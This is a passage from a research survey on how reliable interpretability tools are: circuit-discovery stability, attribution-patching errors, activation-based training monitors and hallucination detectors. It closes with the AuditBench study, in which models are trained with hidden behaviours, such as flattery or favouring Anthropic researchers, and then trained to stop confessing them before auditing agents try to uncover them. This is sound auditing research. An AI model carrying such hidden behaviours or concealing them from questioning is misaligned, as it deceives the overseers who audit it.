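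| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but barely task-specific. Most components in the addition circuit also matter for other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. When a component appeared in only one of two tasks' circuits, ablating it usually harmed other tasks as much as its own. Addition was the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

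Neuron circuits show the opposite pattern, with low reuse, but some neurons do recur. An example's circuit contains about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, so the 3.9% that recur number roughly a thousand. Ablating them lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than ablating a random set of the same size. Each circuit seems to combine a small, stable group of important neurons with many that change from example to example. This fits the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found by averaging scores over many sentences. On indirect object identification, however, removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged.

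Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features did not combine specificity and consistency either. In Gemma-2-2B, they were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. The type of ablation mattered less. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages, the accuracy losses for component circuits correlated at 0.97 with the losses from replacing them with zeros. All the tasks had short answers, so the results could differ on tasks that need longer reasoning.

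Changing the attribution method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. Component circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by the total), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Part of the reason is that EAP-IG favoured MLP blocks, which made up more than 93% of its circuits in the two Gemma models. Relevance patching chose fewer of these shared blocks, but ablating its component circuits lowered accuracy little more than ablating random components of the same kinds. The extra loss averaged 11% of normal accuracy, against 56% for EAP-IG.

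### How far attribution patching is off

Attribution methods can disagree because their estimates are wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared plain attribution patching with real patching on 14 model-task combinations, in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7.4% of the range of true effects for number comparison in Gemma-2-2B to 68.7% for factual recall in Pythia-410M.

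The largest error usually comes from changes in the gradient. If g is the gradient, δ the change in activation and H the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), then

true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. Suppose the output is a² and a patch raises a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and adding it to the estimate gives the true effect of 8.

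Zhang and Wang compute the second term with one extra backward pass. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the error before and after correction.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object identification | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object identification | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
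| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object identification | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, the change in activation was so large that a single correction overshot. In all five models tested on factual recall, errors were still above 30% after five steps. The correction also assumes a smooth function. In the earlier example of min(a, 1), where a falls from 3 to 0, both the gradient and the second derivative are zero at the start, so a one-step correction adds nothing.

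A high ratio of the second term to the first indicates that an estimate may be unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, but a researcher can limit checks to the flagged components.

Such errors matter most near the cutoff for including a part in a circuit. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have missed it without the correction, which moved it up to 12th.

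### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even perfect estimates would not guarantee a single circuit for a task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative "sheaves", subgraphs that can do a task alone, with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, this produced subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two subgraphs. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Over 20 searches, the subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, when the searches differed only in their random starting point, the 20 subgraphs still had only 20 edges in common.

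Standard methods also gave different circuits after changes that should not matter. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. Edge attribution patching selected different edges when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet had already studied this kind of instability in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which treats the output of EAP-IG as a statistical estimate with a variance. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, their study found that gradient-based scores vary widely between inputs.

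The intact model does not necessarily use all the alternatives that Chen and colleagues found. Their accuracy test was lenient, since a subgraph only had to rank the right name above the other name in the prompt, and guessing would succeed half the time. Setting all connections outside the subgraph to zero also changes how the remaining parts work.

Their smallest subgraph illustrates the problem. It has three edges: from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of one head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own, the subgraph reached 86.7% accuracy, but the head cannot use the words to decide where to attend because nothing feeds its query and key. The wrong name appears twice in these prompts and the right name once, so the subgraph may just be counting names.

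Whether the search needed the same three edges depended on how the researchers defined the task. With all three barred, the search found no accurate circuit for the whole task, but it found one for each group when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched the groups separately. Ablating single edges was also misleading, because removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

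### Why there may be no unique circuit

In very small networks, researchers can count the circuits and interpretations that fit. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with a network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, then looked for ways to match the parts of each circuit to logic gates. XOR can be expressed in many ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, which was an undercount because their search did not allow one gate to correspond to several neurons.

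The same behaviour can therefore come from different circuits, and the same circuit can be consistent with different algorithms. Chen and colleagues object that this result concerns simple networks and a different notion of a circuit. They give their own proof that, under assumptions that include local linearity, a task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap.

Their argument rests on the number of possible subsets of edges. Suppose 40 edges each add between 0 and 1 to the logit difference. They have more than a trillion subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 40. Rounded to the nearest thousandth, those totals can take only about 40,000 values, which is an average of about 27 million subsets per value. Many subsets must therefore give almost the same total, and small differences in the total don't change the answer as long as the right token has a clear lead. This shows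 that many subsets can give the same output, but not that the model computes the answer in many different ways.

Finding the smallest circuit is also computationally hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analyse this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). A simple network illustrates the difficulty. Suppose every unit in one layer is active and feeds some units in the next. A unit in the next layer becomes active if at least one of its inputs is active, and the output is correct only if the whole next layer is active. The smallest circuit then needs the smallest set of first-layer units that together feed every unit in the next layer. Finding this set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

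Practical methods take shortcuts, and their results can depend on where they start. Suppose unit A reaches all four units in the next layer, while B reaches two of them and C reaches the other two. A search that removes one unit at a time and tries A first will remove it, because B and C together still reach all four. It cannot then remove B or C, so it stops with two units, although A alone would be enough. If it tries B first, it ends with only A. Both circuits work, and neither contains a unit that the search could still remove.

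### Different circuits with a shared mechanism

Circuits with different edges can still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", where each letter stands for a random word, and has to continue with D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

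Most of the variation between circuits came from rerunning the search on a fresh sample. Circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped less than circuits for the same band, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. But in the largest model, the overlap was 0.37 across bands and 0.39 within a band.

To see whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition (such as rare words), and measured how much accuracy improved in every condition. The average gain in the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain in the condition the edges came from. Edges found only for rare words were therefore almost as useful for common words.

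Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit was too strict. In the largest model, edges found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the shortfall in every model above 70 million parameters. The tiny intersections in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* therefore do not prove that the mechanisms differ. But the circuits in that paper overlap far less, and we cannot tell from their accuracy alone whether they share a mechanism.

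A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. A token at the start of the prompt indicated which rule to use. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

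A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found different circuits that worked almost equally well across frequency bands. Both tasks are narrow, and all the pretrained models belong to one family. The method also produces one result per edge for all token positions, so it could miss a difference in the positions at which the model uses the edge.

### Comparing and scoring circuits

Conclusions about a circuit can also change after the search for it has ended. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary version with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each, they listed the ten heads with the most connections in the circuit. The lists overlapped by 0.67 on average, which corresponds to eight of ten heads in common.

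But many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. Groups of connections had an overlap of 0.16, close to the 0.155 expected by chance. A high overlap can also be close to chance. Repeated searches on the same trained model gave 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77.

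A circuit's accuracy depends on whether the researcher tests only the selected edges or keeps every outgoing connection of the selected components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit that looks nearly complete in that test may get most of its accuracy from connections that were excluded from the circuit during the search.

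Even in a careful test of faithfulness, the worse of two circuits can score higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size on four tasks in pretrained models. They scored faithfulness by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on another set (or the correct answer, for number comparison). When they used activations from other prompts as replacements, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second set in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method.

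Those mistakes were mostly small. The selected circuit was on average 0.9 to 2.0 points worse, or one or two of the 100 test prompts, so some of the reversals may be chance. Zero ablation caused more serious mistakes. In a test with deliberately altered circuits for number comparison, it selected the worse circuit in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points. Zeros had worked best in the ACDC tests on tiny models, so no replacement value is reliably best.

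Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the unusual inputs that a circuit's parts receive when researchers replace the activations outside the circuit. They tested this by restoring some of the original outside activations for 100 misranked pairs. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and new ones. Trying up to 50 restorations per pair made success more likely, but the result on new prompts is good evidence that the replaced activations contributed to the reversals.

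### Claims that survive

Circuits can look more stable when described in larger parts, but in Li and Subramani's experiment, the whole components that recurred across examples no longer distinguished one task from another. Describing circuits by what their parts do works better. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 85% to 100% of the known copying mechanism (induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed them) appeared in all five conditions, while the edges that varied belonged disproportionately to heads with no clear part in it. The claim that these models copy by this method therefore holds across the conditions, even though no single list of edges does.

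Another response is to seek provable guarantees, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan do in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) and Anani and colleagues do in *Certified Circuits* (2026). A stability guarantee would help with circuits that change when someone swaps the names in a prompt, but it would not make a circuit unique. In the network with units A, B and C, a method could return B and C every time and never reveal that A alone is enough.

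Testing on held-out prompts identifies circuits that fit only the examples used to find them, and can also show that a circuit researchers already accept is weak. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the published circuit for indirect object identification matched the model's answers 99% of the time, but the published circuit for completing Python documentation matched only 34%. When two circuits both give the right answers on held-out prompts of the same kind, researchers need to change the conditions or intervene on the parts that differ to tell them apart.

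Sheng and Fu studied proofs that combine several rules. They ablated the parts of each combined-proof circuit that were missing from the circuits for the separate rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. These results directly support the claim that the ablated parts matter specifically for combining rules, although the strength of the support varies by task. The claim can hold even if other circuits are possible.

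A researcher locating a fault can defend the claim that a set of parts is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour, on stated prompts and with a stated replacement for everything else. Before concluding from different circuits that a healthy and a faulty model use different mechanisms, the researcher has to know how much circuits vary when the search is repeated on the same model, and whether each circuit works in the other's conditions. A component circuit is a poor target for repair because removing it is likely to damage other abilities. Neurons that recur across many examples are a better target.

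Repeated searches make claims about circuits more reliable, but they take a lot of compute. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches, or at least five for models with a billion parameters, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Finding its 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten GPU-hours each, in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

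## Tests of activation measurements as warnings

Activation measurements take far less compute than repeated circuit searches. Wang could measure the activations of a small model in about seven seconds, which is fast enough to repeat throughout a training run. But a warning is useful only if it is earlier or more accurate than the signals a developer already has. During training, the obvious one is the loss on held-out text, which needs no separate labels because the next token is the label. For single answers, the signals that take little compute include output token probabilities and the length of the text.

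### Damage that raises the rank

Wang tested the usual assumption that a falling rank is a bad sign by training Qwen3-0.6B for another 1,000 steps in four ways, with three random seeds each. The healthy runs used Dolly, a set of instructions and responses. The other three setups used only one category of Dolly, 15 times the normal learning rate, or eight Dolly examples repeatedly. Wang measured the last layer on 256 held-out passages, after rescaling every token's vector to the same length.

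The last three columns give the difference from the healthy runs in standard deviations.

| Training | Held-out loss | Centred RankMe | Effective rank | Similarity between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | – | – | – |
| One category | 2.59 | +4.2 | +2.4 | −7.5 |
| High learning rate | 3.15 | −3.6 | +1.9 | −7.8 |
| Eight examples | 4.43 | +13.5 | +10.7 | −17.6 |

With eight examples, the loss was 75% worse than in the healthy runs, yet RankMe was higher (877.9 against 812.6), and effective rank nearly doubled, from 175 to 329. Choosing the model with the highest rank would therefore have meant choosing the worst one. During this training, variance moved from the strongest direction, whose share fell from 13.1% to 9.1%, into many weaker ones. Wang does not know why overfitting has this effect.

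The high learning rate lowered centred RankMe. Effective rank rose slightly, but the rise was within the variation between seeds. In a follow-up experiment with the same fault, centred RankMe fell in all three seeds, but the original, uncentred version rose in two of them. The direction of the change depends on the fault and on the details of the formula, so a better threshold cannot fix the inconsistency.

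Only the average similarity between tokens changed in the same direction every time. But it fell about as far in the one-category runs, where the loss rose by just 2.2%, as in the runs that the high learning rate clearly damaged.

Massive activations made a middle layer of the untouched model look collapsed, as measured by effective rank, until Wang rescaled the tokens. Rescaling cut the dominant direction's share of the variance there from 99.5% to 5.8%. In the last layer, it changed the effective rank only from 192.9 to 192.2, presumably because Wang recorded those vectors after the model's final normalisation. A monitor that works on the last layer without rescaling may therefore be useless in a middle layer.

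### Spectral alarms against held-out loss

Wang then tested how soon an alarm would come. For each seed, Wang trained the model normally for 300 steps, then trained four copies of it for another 600. One copy stayed healthy, one got the eight repeated examples, and one got the high learning rate. The fourth switched to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at eight times the normal learning rate. Every fault therefore began at a known step, and Wang took measurements every ten steps.

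The monitor tracked five quantities: centred RankMe, effective rank, the number of directions that hold 95% of the variance, the spectrum's distance from a flat one, and the similarity between tokens. For each, it kept a running sum of evidence for a rise:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

Here z_t is the number of standard deviations by which the quantity exceeds its healthy average. If the quantity stays 2 standard deviations too high, the sum grows by 1.5 each time, whereas under ordinary noise it keeps falling back to zero. A second sum used −z_t to detect a fall. The monitor raised an alarm when any of the ten sums passed its threshold.

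Wang set the thresholds on healthy runs from two seeds and tested them on the third, repeating this for each seed. With three kinds of damage, this gave nine tests. The competing alarm went off when the held-out loss was three standard deviations above its healthy average.

The monitor detected the damage within 60 steps in all nine tests. It did so earlier than the loss in only one test, by ten steps, or one measurement. It detected the damage at the same time as the loss in two tests and later in six, by up to 50 steps. An alarm triggered only by falling RankMe did not detect the repeated examples at any point in the 600 steps.

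The monitor also gave a false alarm on the healthy run of every seed, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, while the loss gave none. One reason is that healthy runs differ from each other. One seed had a centred RankMe of 814.2, against 812.9 and 813.1 for the other two. The standard deviation within runs was 0.5, so that seed was about 2.4 standard deviations above the other two from the start, which adds 1.9 to the sum at every measurement. At that rate the sum passes even a threshold of 12 after about seven measurements, and the actual false alarm on this seed came after six.

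Two healthy runs are also too few to calibrate ten tests. Keeping the total risk of a false alarm at 5% would limit each test to a risk of 0.5%, and two runs can't establish a rate that low. Wang later tried subtracting each run's value at the moment of copying, which removed one of the three false alarms.

A correct alarm still needs interpretation, because a model can forget one task while learning the intended one. In the runs on maths problems, loss on Dolly rose from 2.58 to 2.98, but loss on new GSM8K problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10.

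The monitor's advantage over the loss is that it helps identify the fault. RankMe's first change was a rise with the repeated examples, but usually a fall with the other two kinds of damage. This difference could help with triage once the loss has shown a problem. So far the evidence comes from one model with 0.6 billion parameters. The comparison also favored the loss, which was almost free of noise because it was measured on the same passages each time.

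### Changes that the loss does not show

Held-out loss can also mislead, and in one experiment in *Less is More*, local intrinsic dimension was a better guide to when to stop training. The researchers trained a model to keep track of what a user wants during a conversation. Its validation loss reached a minimum after about 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop. But validation accuracy kept improving and local intrinsic dimension kept falling until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches. The dimension followed almost the same curve on the training data, so a developer could have used it without a labelled validation set. A developer who had such a set could have used validation accuracy directly.

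In their modular-addition experiment, the same researchers trained tiny transformers on between 10% and 50% of all possible sums. All the models soon did almost perfectly on their training sums, so the researchers could not tell from training accuracy which had learned a general method. The models trained on 10% or 15% of the sums did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and their local dimension stayed roughly flat after an early rise. The other models did generalise, and their local dimension fell sharply. The researchers could therefore identify the successful runs from training data alone, but the fall came at the same time as the improvement on new sums, not before it.

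When local dimension rose from about 7.3 to 8 during overfitting on emotion recognition, the overfitting was also visible in validation loss. Wang fixed an alarm threshold in advance and counted false alarms on healthy runs, but the researchers in these three experiments did not. Measuring local dimension also takes more computation than a spectral measurement. For a typical dataset it took about ten minutes on a GPU and 20 on a CPU, and tracking it closely through one addition run took 48 CPU core-hours.

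A threshold would be hard to set because geometry also changes a lot in healthy training. Li and colleagues measured effective rank in checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia models. It fell quickly at the start of pretraining, grew two- or threefold, then shrank again, while the loss declined steadily. The phases coincided with different kinds of learning. In the Pythia models, predictions matched the statistics of short word sequences most closely near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mainly during the later contraction.

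Training after this stage changes the rank again. Fine-tuning on example answers and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers both raised it, and the models got better on data like their training data but less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as correct answers to maths problems, lowered both the rank and the variety of the answers. An alarm calibrated during one of these stages would probably go off at the start of the next, even if nothing was wrong. Li and colleagues found information that the loss curve does not show, but they did not test it as an alarm.

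### Comparing finished models

If geometry reflects what a model has learned, it might also help a developer choose between models. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 everyday prompts. They recorded two measures of the activations, effective rank and the participation ratio, and one of the output, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is.

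They compared the three measurements with scores on three standard benchmarks. All nine correlations were negative, from about −0.32 to −0.75, but only the one between output entropy and a reasoning benchmark was statistically significant at the 5% level. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 37% of the time. Neither activation measurement correlated significantly with any benchmark, though with only eight models, the comparison may have missed useful correlations.

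Model size is a predictor that anyone can look up without running the model. Larger models had lower entropy, with a correlation of −0.85. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, entropy had a rank correlation of −0.80 with accuracy, but this shrank to −0.29 and was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for size.

The activation measurements tracked performance better on a task that the researchers designed around them, in which models continued patterns of symbols. Models with a lower participation ratio or effective rank tended to score higher (correlations of −0.79 and −0.71). The researchers suggest watching for sudden rises in rank as an early warning in deployed models, but they did not test this.

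### Spectral detectors for single answers

Other researchers use spectra to judge whether a single answer is a hallucination, meaning a fluent answer that is false or has no support in its source. They usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, which here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer.

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) tracks the spectrum of a model's activations as the model writes. It stacks the activations of the most recent tokens, from several layers, into a matrix and computes 22 statistics from its singular values, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the entropy and the distance from the spectrum that pure noise would produce. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled answers, uses the sequence of statistics to classify the answer.

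On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, EigenTrack's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.94 on seven models. On LLaMa-7B it was 0.894, compared with 0.871 for LapEigvals, which uses the spectrum of attention weights, and 0.809 for SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers. The comparison did not include a linear probe or a test of answer length.

The labels make these scores hard to interpret. For each passage, the model received one question about it and one unrelated question, and the researchers labelled replies to the unrelated question as hallucinations. Another model checked the answers for consistency. A detector could score well by detecting that the question doesn't match the passage, even if it couldn't recognise an error in an answer to a relevant question.

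EigenTrack was also tested on whether it could detect unfamiliar input, by separating questions about law from general web questions. On LLaMa-7B it scored 0.924. ODIN, a method based on the model's confidence, scored 0.921 without training on any legal questions, and the plain maximum output probability scored 0.720. ODIN therefore achieved almost all of EigenTrack's gain over that simple baseline by making better use of confidence.

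Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, starts from attention weights. The method treats the tokens as points in a network and the attention between them as links, then computes the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of a matrix that describes the network (its Laplacian). A formula from physics turns them into a "free energy":

F(β) = −(1/β) ln(Σ exp(−βλᵢ))

Small values of β give an average over all the eigenvalues, and larger values give more weight to the smallest eigenvalues. Khazem computes F for 20 values of β, along with three related quantities, and trains a logistic classifier on the results from every layer.

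Across six models and six datasets, this classifier had a mean AUROC of 0.763. The baselines that need little computation were maximum output probability, at 0.530, and a score based on the probability of the whole answer, at 0.639. The best earlier spectral method reached 0.739. Methods that use hidden states scored between 0.67 and 0.68, but Khazem took these scores from other papers with different test conditions, so they don't show which approach is better.

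Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. A classifier trained on one Llama model averaged about 0.83 on five other models, higher than the 0.763 average for classifiers trained and tested on the same model. A later analysis of the same features gives a mean of 0.798 instead of 0.763, a difference larger than the claimed gain of 0.024 over the best earlier spectral method.

Khazem's label-free version measures how far the eigenvalues depart from a pattern typical of random matrices. It had a mean AUROC of 0.71. Hallucinations departed further from the pattern than correct answers did on general questions, but less far on maths problems, so someone has to label a few examples from each task to find out whether a high score indicates a hallucination.

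### Length and wording

Answer length is a particular problem for free energy, F, because its formula sums over eigenvalues and a text of n tokens has n of them. At Khazem's smallest β, 0.01, nearly every term in the sum is close to 1, so the sum is close to n and F is roughly −100 ln n. F is then about −460 for 100 tokens and −530 for 200. The classifier therefore receives a nearly direct measure of length, and Khazem reports no baseline that uses length alone.

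*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer on datasets including HaluEval, and that baselines using simple length statistics often matched or outperformed sophisticated detectors.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) measured how much length contributes to spectral features of attention. Controlling for length lowered AUROC by up to 0.28, but the strongest features still scored between 0.62 and 0.84, so length did not fully explain the signal. The direction of the signal changed here too. Hallucinations were associated with attention concentrated on too few tokens on HaluEval, and with attention spread too thinly on the medical benchmark MedHallu.

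The wording of an answer can also reveal whether it is hallucinated. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. In the versions of HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal dataset that it examined, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A control that used only the words of the answers scored 0.98 on HaluEval and at least 0.69 on the other three. Across these four datasets, the control's score accounted for 81% of the variation in the detectors' scores, compared with 8% on two datasets of freely written answers.

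In that test, the methods that need no labels scored near chance, including HaloScope, which had reached 0.861 in EigenTrack's comparison on HaluEval. The test did not include EigenTrack, which does use labels, so the result does not show how EigenTrack would do on freely written answers.

### Simple probes and unfamiliar data

Probes trained on labelled answers did much better on one of these two datasets, HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields. SAPLMA, a 2023 method that uses a logistic probe on the last token's activations, scored about 0.91 on it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, which uses the differences between four layers and has 49,164 inputs on their largest Llama model, scored within 0.004 of SAPLMA. A new spectral method for detecting hallucinations should therefore have to beat a plain linear probe on the same data.

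But no method scored significantly better than chance on RAGTruth, in which models answer from supplied documents and human experts mark the errors. Scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.57. A probe that works on one kind of question can thus be useless on another, even when trained on labels from the new dataset.

Moving a trained detector to new data is even harder. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Linear probes and more elaborate methods both performed close to random, and in general the elaborate methods had no clear advantage.

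One possible reason is that activations reflect how the model produced an answer more than whether it is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that hidden states mainly encode whether the model is recalling something it learned. Detectors therefore did well on false answers that had little connection to the question, but poorly when the model recalled a false association by the same process it uses for facts. For instance, a model that has learned to associate Australia's capital with Sydney may have much the same activations when it gives that answer as when it correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Such errors were more common on popular topics, so a detector that misses them may fail on the questions people ask most.

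*Grounding Probes* (2026) detected hallucinations in finished text from the hidden states of a model other than the one that wrote it. This is useful for checking closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot record. It also means that a high probe score does not prove that the original model had any internal sign of its mistake, since the evidence may be in the text.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides the best evidence of a signal beyond length. Its detector, the Latent Critic, uses a model's internal states. The researchers sorted outputs into four groups by length. The Latent Critic's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 across the groups, and it beat an external judge (0.894 to 0.968) in every group. Length could still help in the longest group, which runs from 174 to 854 characters, but there is less room for that in the next longest, which covers only 128 to 174.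 Among the longest tenth of outputs, the Latent Critic's AUROC fell to 0.865, but that figure is uncertain because it rests on only 31 cases.

### Checking what an alarm responds to

Scoring each group separately is a good check for other differences too. Suppose a test mixes equal numbers of answers to two families of prompts, and the model is wrong on 80% of one family and 20% of the other. A detector that only recognises the family gets an AUROC of 0.80, although it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either family. *Grounding Probes* warns that pooling answers made its headline results look better, and gives separate scores for each model that wrote the answers.

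Token position needs a similar check. If correct answers end with a full stop and wrong ones tend to run into a length limit, a probe on the last token can learn to distinguish the two endings. Comparing answers after the same number of tokens removes this cue. Ettori and colleagues varied how much of the answer EigenTrack could use, and its AUROC rose sharply within the first few tokens, so the final length cannot be the only signal in their data. For measurements on whole models, prompt length also matters. Chakraborty and colleagues found a correlation between output entropy and a test of ambiguous sentences that ranged from −0.44 to −0.87, depending on how much text the models had received.

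The effect of normalisation is easier to check, because the developer can compute the measurement with and without rescaling the tokens, and with and without subtracting the mean. If the measurement rises under one choice and falls under another, as RankMe did at a high learning rate, the developer should not base an alarm on that measurement.

The table lists the cheapest comparison that researchers made for each main finding and what it leaves open.

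| Finding | Compared with | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Rank monitor detects damage (Wang) | Held-out loss | Larger models; more healthy runs |
| Local dimension tracks generalisation (*Less is More*) | Validation loss and accuracy | False alarms on healthy runs |
| Output entropy predicts truthfulness (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Model size | Whether any link remains in a larger sample |
| EigenTrack detects hallucinations | Agreement between sampled answers | Output probability, length, a linear probe |
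| EigenTrack detects legal questions | Output confidence | The vocabulary of the questions |
| Free energy detects hallucinations (Khazem) | Output probability | Length; a linear probe on the same data |
| Linear probes detect hallucinations on HaluBench (Hussain and Kantarcioglu) | Wording of the answers | Why the same probes fail on RAGTruth |
| Latent Critic detects hallucinations | An external judge, by length group | The longest outputs |

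## Tests on models with planted behaviours

Tests of hallucination detectors often went wrong because of their labels. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model, called a "model organism", to have a known hidden behaviour. They then give an investigator the model and some tools, and check whether the investigator can name the behaviour. The investigator is now usually another language model, because people cannot repeat the test once they have learned the answer. A tool's value is how much it adds to what the investigator could find by simply talking to the model.

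### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison of tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. In a summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on conversations initially confessed to the behaviour about 9% of the time, and those trained on documents about 51%. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning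 on corrected replies or a stronger method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. After KTO, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, 11,648 in total.

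Four of the tools changed how the agent prompted the target or gave the agent transcripts from another auditing system, Petri. Three "scaffolded" tools used an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts. The other five used the target's internals: the logit lens, sparse-autoencoder features, an activation oracle, and two kinds of steering. None of the 13 configurations traced circuits, so AuditBench provides no evidence about circuit tracing. The two steering tools are not activation-only diagnostics, because they change the activations.

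| Configuration | Success rate, all models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling (writing the start of the target's reply) | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

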